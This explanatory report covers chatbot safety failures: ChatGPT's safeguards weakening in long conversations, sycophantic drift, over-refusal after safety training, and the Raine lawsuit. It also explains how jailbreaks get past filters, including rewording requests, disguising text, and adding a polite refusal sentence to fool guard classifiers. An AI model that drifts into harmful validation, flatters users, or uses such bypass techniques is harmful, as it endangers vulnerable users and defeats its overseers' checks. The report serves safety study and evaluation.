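Anthropic also promised to explain product decisions more fully on a new X account for developers. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that developers need information during an incident, rather than a detailed explanation weeks later.

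Both times, Anthropic denied that it ever intentionally degraded its models. It made an exception in June 2026, when the system card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed a safeguard that would weaken answers about frontier AI development without notifying the user, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. When limits are hidden, neither users nor the engineers who read their complaints can easily tell a deliberate restriction from a fault. Suspicion persisted into November, when Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage users' work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026).

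## ChatGPT in long conversations: safeguards that weaken as a chat goes on

While the faults in Claude came with changes Anthropic had made to its software, ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken during a single conversation even without a change to the product. OpenAI acknowledged on August 26, 2025, that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its training was meant to prevent. The output classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious such answers were and let them through.

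OpenAI gave no rate for these failures and did not explain their cause, but research on long conversations suggests some likely explanations.

### Why safeguards weaken

If most safety training examples are a few messages long, little of the training teaches the model to refuse a harmful request two hundred messages into a chat.

Earlier safety tests had the same gap because they used short prompts, according to *When Refusals Fail* (2025). The paper tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) on harmless and harmful tasks, padded with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. Padding of the same length made some models refuse more often and others less often. Length alone can therefore change how often a model refuses, but it doesn't make every model more compliant.

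Safety can also fall in a short conversation. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese medical conversations, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 for the first answer to 6.5 for the second and 5.5 for the third. Models specialised in medicine dropped below 4.0 by the third answer, perhaps because their extra training had weakened their refusals. The content of the earlier messages probably matters more than their number.

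Much of a long chat is the model's own replies, which act as examples for the next one. A chatbot that has spent hours validating someone's feelings therefore has many examples of validation to imitate. Grok imitated the tone of hateful threads in a similar way. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, 2026) tested three leading models in long mental health dialogues and attributes their gradual lapses to attempts at comfort and empathy. The models crossed a safety boundary after an average of 9.21 turns when the messages followed a fixed progression, and after 4.64 when the messages adapted to the model's replies.

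An invented example shows how such an effect could escape a test. Suppose that a model has a 0.1% chance of answering the first message harmfully, and that each accommodating reply in the transcript multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by 1.05. After n such replies, the odds are about

0.001 × 1.05ⁿ

The chance of a harmful answer is then about 1% after 50 replies, 12% after 100 and 60% after 150. Testing with single messages would still give a figure of 0.1%.

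The user's messages can also weaken a model's position. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) examined health conversations in which the user kept raising alternative explanations. The models became less committed to their initial position and worse at recognising the right explanation when the user offered it. They could confirm a wrong self-diagnosis, a form of sycophancy.

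*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) measured safety throughout conversations in which the user kept pursuing a harmful aim. Models from several developers gave fewer safe responses as the conversations went on, and a safe first answer did not guarantee safe later ones. The paper attributes the decline to the user's persistence rather than the number of turns, but it does not isolate the mechanism, so the evidence that safeguards weaken is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation.

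A filter that judges one message at a time will miss many warning signs that depend on earlier messages. For example, a question about where a colleague parks is ordinary unless the user has spent the past hour describing a wish to hurt that colleague.

Models can have the same trouble connecting pieces of text. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model refused every harmful request that the text stated directly, but they refused less reliably when they had to infer the aim from scattered fragments. The safety training also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

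### Raine v. OpenAI

On the day OpenAI published its statement, the parents of Adam Raine sued the company in San Francisco (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Their son, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He was using GPT-4o, but he died two weeks before OpenAI released the update that made the model flatter its users.

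In their *First Amended Complaint*, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. An image he sent on his last day scored 0% for self-harm risk, despite the messages before it. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

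If these figures are right, the classifiers detected much of the danger, but the product did not respond adequately to their flags. A single flag is weak evidence, though, because signs of suicidal thinking are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that they appear in about 0.05% of messages. If a classifier caught 99% of those messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, then in a million messages it would flag 495 of the 500 real cases and about 10,000 others, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct.

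Hundreds of flags from one person are much stronger evidence than a single flag. The parents allege that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations for such patterns, but did not use its ability to intervene in conversations about self-harm. A monitor that tracked only the share of messages flagged could have missed the rise in the number of flags. According to the complaint, the teenager's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, so the share may have changed little.

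The parents also claim that OpenAI twice relaxed its written rules on self-harm. They say ChatGPT was originally meant to refuse outright. On May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI allegedly told it to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". On February 12, 2025, according to the complaint, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its category of disallowed content and instead told the model to take extra care in risky situations.

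In its August statement, OpenAI gives a different history, saying that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive, empathic language, which is more than an outright refusal. The dates of the rule changes also can't show when ChatGPT's behaviour changed, because a written rule affects a model only once OpenAI uses it in training or in the system prompt.

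A rule against ending the conversation is defensible because a person in crisis may take a flat refusal as rejection. But the rule also makes conversations longer, and OpenAI's safeguards were least reliable in long conversations.

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025 with a court filing that called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. Whether or not ChatGPT's answers caused the death, a conversation could contain both these referrals and the harmful answers his parents allege. OpenAI's own example in August was of a chatbot that first points to a hotline and later breaks its safeguards.

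At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines, says in its *Case Update* that the San Francisco court will handle suits over GPT-4o from several California counties together. The litigation was ongoing when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared on December 1.

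Other plaintiffs have since sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced on October 14, along with five private complaints.

### The October 2025 repair

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health clinicians. It then published scores from before and after the update in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) scored both versions again, along with a new one. The table gives the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies.

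| Test | Date of card | GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | October | 0.273 | 0.926 | – |
| Mental health | November | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Emotional reliance | October | 0.507 | 0.976 | – |
| Emotional reliance | November | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| Self-harm intent | October | 0.874 | 0.933 | – |
| Self-harm intent | November | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.909 |

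The mental health test covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced both tests in October and then ran them on the August version.

OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its existing models did badly, so the August version's score of 0.273 doesn't mean that it mishandled 73% of such conversations in real use. This selection also exaggerates improvement. If two equally good models each fail on 1% of prompts, but on different ones, then on a test built only from the first model's failures, the first would score zero and the second close to 100%.

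Other measurements suggest a real but smaller improvement. OpenAI estimates that answers in recent traffic that fell short of its standards became 65% less common in difficult mental health conversations and about 80% less common where users showed emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired answers in mental health conversations, 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another on what counted as a good answer only 71% to 77% of the time.

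OpenAI also created a set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. This is the most direct test of the weakness from August.

The cards also differ on how much changed. The August version's score for emotional reliance is 0.507 in one and 0.688 in the other. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change, and the 18-point difference for the same model suggests that this one did. The October card reports a gain of about six points for self-harm intent, while the November card reports none.

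Not every model in ChatGPT improved as much. GPT-5 Thinking, the slower reasoning model, scored 0.466 on mental health in November, and its successor scored 0.684. OpenAI reduced the risk by rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, but this works only if ChatGPT detects that a conversation is sensitive.

### Losses in later versions

GPT-5.1 Instant lost some of the gains within six weeks. Compared with the October version, its failure rate rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on the mental health test and from 1.4% to 5.5% on the emotional reliance test. OpenAI called both regressions slight. Early measurements on real users suggested that the model did slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI had made the model more conversational, which may have encouraged attachment, though the company did not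 give this as a cause.

These tests typically used very long conversations that already contained bad answers from earlier models, and OpenAI graded only the new model's final reply. That is a good way to check whether a model will copy a bad example, but it can't show whether the model would have led the conversation to that point itself.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes, and each of the model's replies counts toward the result. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reported a second set of results. The table shows the share of replies in the self-harm conversations that complied with policy.

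| Model | March 2026 card | May 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.845 | 0.842 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.920 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.911 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | 0.913 |

GPT-5.2 Instant did best in both cards, and its two successors did slightly worse. The emotional reliance score fell from 0.995 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.963 for GPT-5.5 Instant, a drop that OpenAI did not find statistically significant. Scores had therefore already fallen between models before GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score declined.

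The share of replies that follow policy can be much higher than the share of conversations with no violations. GPT-5.5 Instant's score of 0.913 means that about one reply in 11 broke policy. If those failures were spread at random, only 16% of conversations with 20 replies would be free of them. If they were concentrated in a few conversations, the share could be as high as 91%. Anthropic reports the share of long conversations that Claude handled acceptably, which is closer to what matters to an individual user.

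In the system cards for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI noted that online tests had found no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, and promised to investigate why these results differed from its offline ones. The online results are only mildly reassuring, because such tests contain few relevant messages. If each version in an A/B test answered a million messages, about 500 per version would contain signs of suicidal thinking. If the old model mishandled 2% of them and the new one 3%, the counts would be 10 and 15. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, so the test could miss a rise of half in the failure rate.

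### Safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use earlier signs of distress or harmful intent when it interprets a later request, according to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The company added safety summaries, which carry such context from one conversation to the next.

A separate model writes these summaries as short, factual notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Without them, someone could mention suicidal intent in one chat and then start another in which the model had no record of it. OpenAI had identified this problem in August 2025.

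In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%, which would still leave most responses unsafe.

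The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, so some contained errors that could make ChatGPT too cautious or not cautious enough. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so the feature seems to have avoided the heavy over-refusal seen in the small reasoning models.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger emerges from context instead of an explicit request.

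### Outside tests of ChatGPT's teen protections

Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, worked with a Stanford Medicine laboratory to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. In November 2025 it reported that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions that affect 20% of young people.

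On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, prompts and classifiers for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to people aged 13 to 17. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October, testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. The organisation rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

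Child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT's answers to those prompts included each kind of help.

| The answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
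| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The most worrying result is the drop in hotline referrals on suicide and self-harm prompts, from 88% to 77% of answers. The drop from 77% to 74% in answers that named any resource amounts to only about six prompts and could be noise.

ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Before it, almost every answer to these prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did. Without such questions, the model has less information for its next reply.

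Common Sense Media acknowledges that changes in the underlying model could explain some of these differences. OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's models in August, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor in OpenAI's own self-harm tests. The new teen settings may not have caused the drop in referrals.

ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally did not provide self-harm methods. It failed mainly at connecting teenagers with help.

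The alerts for parents were unreliable. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert. In weeks of other testing, parents received four alerts. Two came before the launch, including one that arrived three days after the first serious disclosure. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than how serious a teenager's messages are.

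OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than that and others hadn't, but Common Sense Media doesn't say how many of each. The accounts that produced alerts had long histories and had also been linked for a long time, so the tests can't fully separate the two explanations. Either way, a parent who has just linked an account can't assume that the alerts already work.

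Some protections also failed to account for what a teenager had already done or written. Testers saw only two reminders to take a break, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. One tester described symptoms of psychosis, then told ChatGPT to forget them because it had been a joke. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult.

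A teenager who registers as an adult may get none of the teen protections. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age but never switched the accounts to the teen version.

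## Jailbreaks: how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards

People who write jailbreaks are trying to defeat a model's safeguards, and with enough time they usually succeed, so researchers measure how much time or money it takes. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on all or most of the harmful requests in a subject. Someone who wants to build a weapon has many questions and may not be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is of little use.

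In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to look for a universal jailbreak in a version of Claude with new filters. It then published how many people tried, roughly how long they spent and how many succeeded.

### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic calls the filters constitutional classifiers. Their training starts from a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content to allow or block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the test, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

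*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the post, describes how Anthropic turns this list into training data. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes requests for every category, then answers them. Software makes more versions of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it or rewriting it in the style of a known jailbreak. A model also invents new attacks. Anthropic adds harmless requests from contractors so the classifiers learn what to let through. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

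The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. After every token of Claude's answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Whether it stops an answer therefore depends only on the highest estimate. For example, with a threshold of 0.6 and estimates of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, it stops the answer at the second token.

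The training takes this into account gradually. If s is the estimate at a given token and m is the highest estimate so far, the classifier trains on

(1 - ω)s + ωm

where ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three-quarters of training. Early on, training corrects the estimate at every token, which keeps the learning stable. Later it corrects the highest one, which matches how the product uses the classifier.

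Anthropic first tested a prototype in a private bug bounty. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

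Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the participants' prompts to see how much each guardrail contributed. Normal safety training reduced the share of prompts that got harmful answers only slightly, from about 16% to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

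Anthropic made a more practical version by training smaller classifiers with more examples of harmless content. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The post describes the test set as 10,000 generated prompts, while the paper reports the result for 5,681 attacks of kinds left out of the training data. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant, although it was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

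### The public test of February 2025

The public test ran from February 3 to 10 and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh.

Only one of the four, a team of two, found a jailbreak that Anthropic considered universal. Another's jailbreak was borderline, because it required feeding the model parts of the last answer. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

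Participants spent an average of 11 hours each, and about 1.2% of them passed every level. The true share may be lower, because Anthropic's chart gives 339 as both the number of participants and the number who passed the first level. The participant count may therefore leave out people who tried that level and failed.

Two features of the test made it easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas during a real attack it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness it found. The seven-day limit made the test harder, because a real attacker could keep trying for longer.

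The 4.4% success rate in the automated tests is the share of prompts in a particular collection that worked. Nobody could have inferred from it how long the filters would hold out against the participants, who could keep changing their prompts until one worked.

### The 2026 successor

The original classifiers judged the request and the answer separately. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent text, or get Claude to phrase its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" that reads the request and answer together. It cost about 50% more to run than the original pair, so Anthropic looked for a cheap way to decide which conversations needed it.

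The solution was a linear probe, a small calculation on the hidden states that Claude computes anyway. If h is a list of these numbers and w is a list of learned weights, the probe calculates

z = w · h + b

where b is a learned constant, and a higher z means the text looks more harmful. This needs very little computing. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

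When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a second classifier checks the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives -3, the result is -0.25, so with a cut-off of zero the answer would go through even though the probe flagged it. Combining the two scores works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

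Human testers attacked four versions of the system. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
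| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. None of them found a jailbreak that got all eight answers, and the only high-risk jailbreak they found took 30 hours. But these counts are small. At the older system's rate, testers would expect to find about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The final version is probably better than the original, but the data can't show that it is better than the two versions in between.

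The reduction in compute is much clearer than the reduction in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the 2025 figure measured the rise in all refusals under a different set of rules. Their figure for the older pair of classifiers is 0.073%, so refusals fell by only about a third.

Whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who is looking. Bounty participants found none in the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

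### Expert time as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first model's safeguards against biological misuse. Getting past the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

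By then, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and this remained true of the models whose results became public in 2026. The Decoder reported that UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. According to the security company Penligent, UK AISI also found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released in July, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

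Hours of effort are easier to interpret than a success rate because they give some indication of who could manage an attack, but they are a rough measure. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in any given minute of searching, a single seven-hour search is consistent with an average anywhere from about two to 280 hours. A single 10-minute search is consistent with an average from about three minutes to almost seven hours. These ranges overlap, so the better evidence that the second model was harder to break is that the known weakness no longer worked.

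The figures also measure only the effort of finding a jailbreak for the first time. A novice working alone would need far longer than UK AISI's staff to find one. But if the finder publishes it, others can use it within a few minutes and without expertise until the vendor fixes the weakness.

### Why protection is uneven

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, measures the effort a jailbreak takes in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, some published and some home-made. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on four models. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

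| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the experts' combinations worked against Grok 4.5. A jailbreak that works in at least one subject costs $58, and most of the jailbreaks found at random worked in only one. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates this result by saying that $58 bought an attack that worked in every subject. All four companies have since released newer models.

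Such gaps arise mainly because some companies have put more into their safeguards than others. UK AISI found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist attack. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can process a language or code that the classifier monitoring it cannot.

The effort a jailbreak takes varies by subject because many classifiers cover only one. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, reports that getting past safeguards took five hours of work for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Timm and colleagues report that experts combining jailbreak techniques found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but that the newer model did no better in the other subjects.

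Some subjects are also harder to restrict without getting in the way of legitimate users. Few people outside laboratories need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, but security professionals break into systems as part of their job, with the owners' permission. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, a wider safety margin than it used for earlier models.

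Larger classifiers cost more to run but are generally more robust, as Sharma and colleagues found when they trained five sizes on the same data. Vendors may also save their best protection for their most capable models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists Sol and Terra, but not Luna, the cheapest of the three models, as having new classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it answers. OpenAI says it adapts the safeguards to what each model can do, which is reasonable if Luna is also less dangerous.

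Models with downloadable weights are the hardest to protect. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply train away the refusals or switch off the classifiers, and the developer can't repair a copy that someone else is running.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A test with fixed prompts measures how a model handles existing attacks. Vendors often patch the famous ones, so a good score may show only that a vendor has kept up with published attacks. It is weak evidence of how the model would handle attackers who learn from each refusal.

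*aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of models on safety, security and privacy, shows how large the difference can be. It used two sets of known jailbreaks, one based on ciphers, and PAIR, an adaptive attack in which a second model keeps revising its prompt in response to the target's answers. The table shows robustness scores out of 100, where higher is better.

| Model | Known jailbreaks | Ciphers | Adaptive attack |
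|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |

Grok 4.1 and Claude 4.5 appear equally safe against known jailbreaks, but their scores differ by 58 points under the adaptive attack. Qwen3.5-27B has the best score of the five models, but its weights are public, so an attacker can modify the model directly instead of trying to get past its safeguards with prompts.

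*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original tests of most of them had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the original tests used fixed prompts or weak automated attacks that took no account of the defence. The researchers designed attacks for each defence, using automated search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

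The same problem limits FAR.AI's results. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that learn from the target's responses, which they plan to add later. They found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but UK AISI's experts found them in both families before launch. OpenAI's repairs may explain part of the difference. Still, withstanding 1,500 fixed combinations is a low bar, and Timm and colleagues present it as a minimum standard, not as proof of security.

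Vendors have responded mainly by testing against stronger attackers. Anthropic pays bounties to people who adapt their attacks to its classifiers. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 GPUs running for a year, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Its jailbreak test also uses attackers that probe and adjust during a conversation, and OpenAI reports the worst case instead of the average. The test excludes the production classifiers, so it measures only the model's own refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on it as GPT-5.5.

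For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. This is a good way to catch a regression, but it is another fixed test, so it can't show how the model would handle new attacks, which keep appearing. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### How little pressure can be enough

Many jailbreaks involve no technical skill. In Anthropic's private bounty, the two most successful strategies were rewording a harmful question so that it sounded innocent and getting very long answers, which earned points from the grader because of their length. More than 30 reports got a useful answer to the easiest question, but only four got one to the hardest.

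Rewording a request can work because refusals learned from examples don't always carry over to new phrasing. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied this with harmless requests that look risky. They built a set of about 10,000 prompts, made up of 2,000 originals and their paraphrases, and looked for cases where a model refused one prompt but answered a similar one. For each refusal, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered and scored how differently it had processed them compared with the refused prompt.

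Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, refused almost the same share of prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%. But 40.9% of Mistral's refusals scored above the threshold for serious inconsistency, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. An overall refusal rate therefore may not show how much a model's refusals depend on a prompt's wording.

The study is limited as evidence about jailbreaks because Anonto and colleagues tested mostly older models and did not use harmful requests. Their standard for a paraphrase was fairly loose, so some pairs may differ in meaning as well as wording. Their score measures differences in processing rather than the number of reversals. It is still reasonable to expect some harmful requests to cross the same uneven boundary in the other direction.

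Classifiers have a similar weakness. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guard models, classifiers that developers can download to check other models' answers. They added a polite sentence of refusal to harmful answers and changed nothing else. The worst affected model, WildGuard-7B, switched its label from harmful to harmless on up to 37.7% of the harmful answers in one test set. Adding unrelated or neutral sentences had this effect on only 0.7%.

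WildGuard-7B caught only 67.4% of those answers without the added sentence and fewer than 30% with it. In a second test set, up to 59.4% of verdicts changed, depending on where the sentence appeared.

The cause is WildGuard's training data, which includes 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled harmless. The guard could therefore learn to treat a refusal as safe without checking what comes after it. Two guards whose training data included more varied safe answers were much less affected, at about 5%. Smaller guards generally did worse than larger ones from the same family, by six to seven percentage points on average.

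Feng and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining, by finding and suppressing the few internal components most responsible for it. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's or OpenAI's private classifiers have this particular flaw, but any classifier can learn a similar shortcut if its training examples allow it.

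### From a jailbreak to real harm

When a model complies with a harmful request, its answer may still be wrong, vague or already available in a library. UK AISI warns that its measure of compliance doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It got 74.2% right without a jailbreak, but 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks that disguise the text. Guessing would score about 25%, so the second jailbreak removed most of the model's advantage over chance.

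But not every jailbreak makes a model less capable. With the universal jailbreaks in UK AISI's December report, models answered nearly as accurately as an unprotected model. The jailbreaks UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of hacking skill, according to Penligent.

Causing harm usually also takes more than one answer. In Anthropic's private bounty, the best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting the detailed answer needed for each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that partial protection can greatly reduce the danger. Such calculations assume that the steps are independent and equally hard. They don't apply if the attacker can get the missing answers from another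 source, such as a less protected model.

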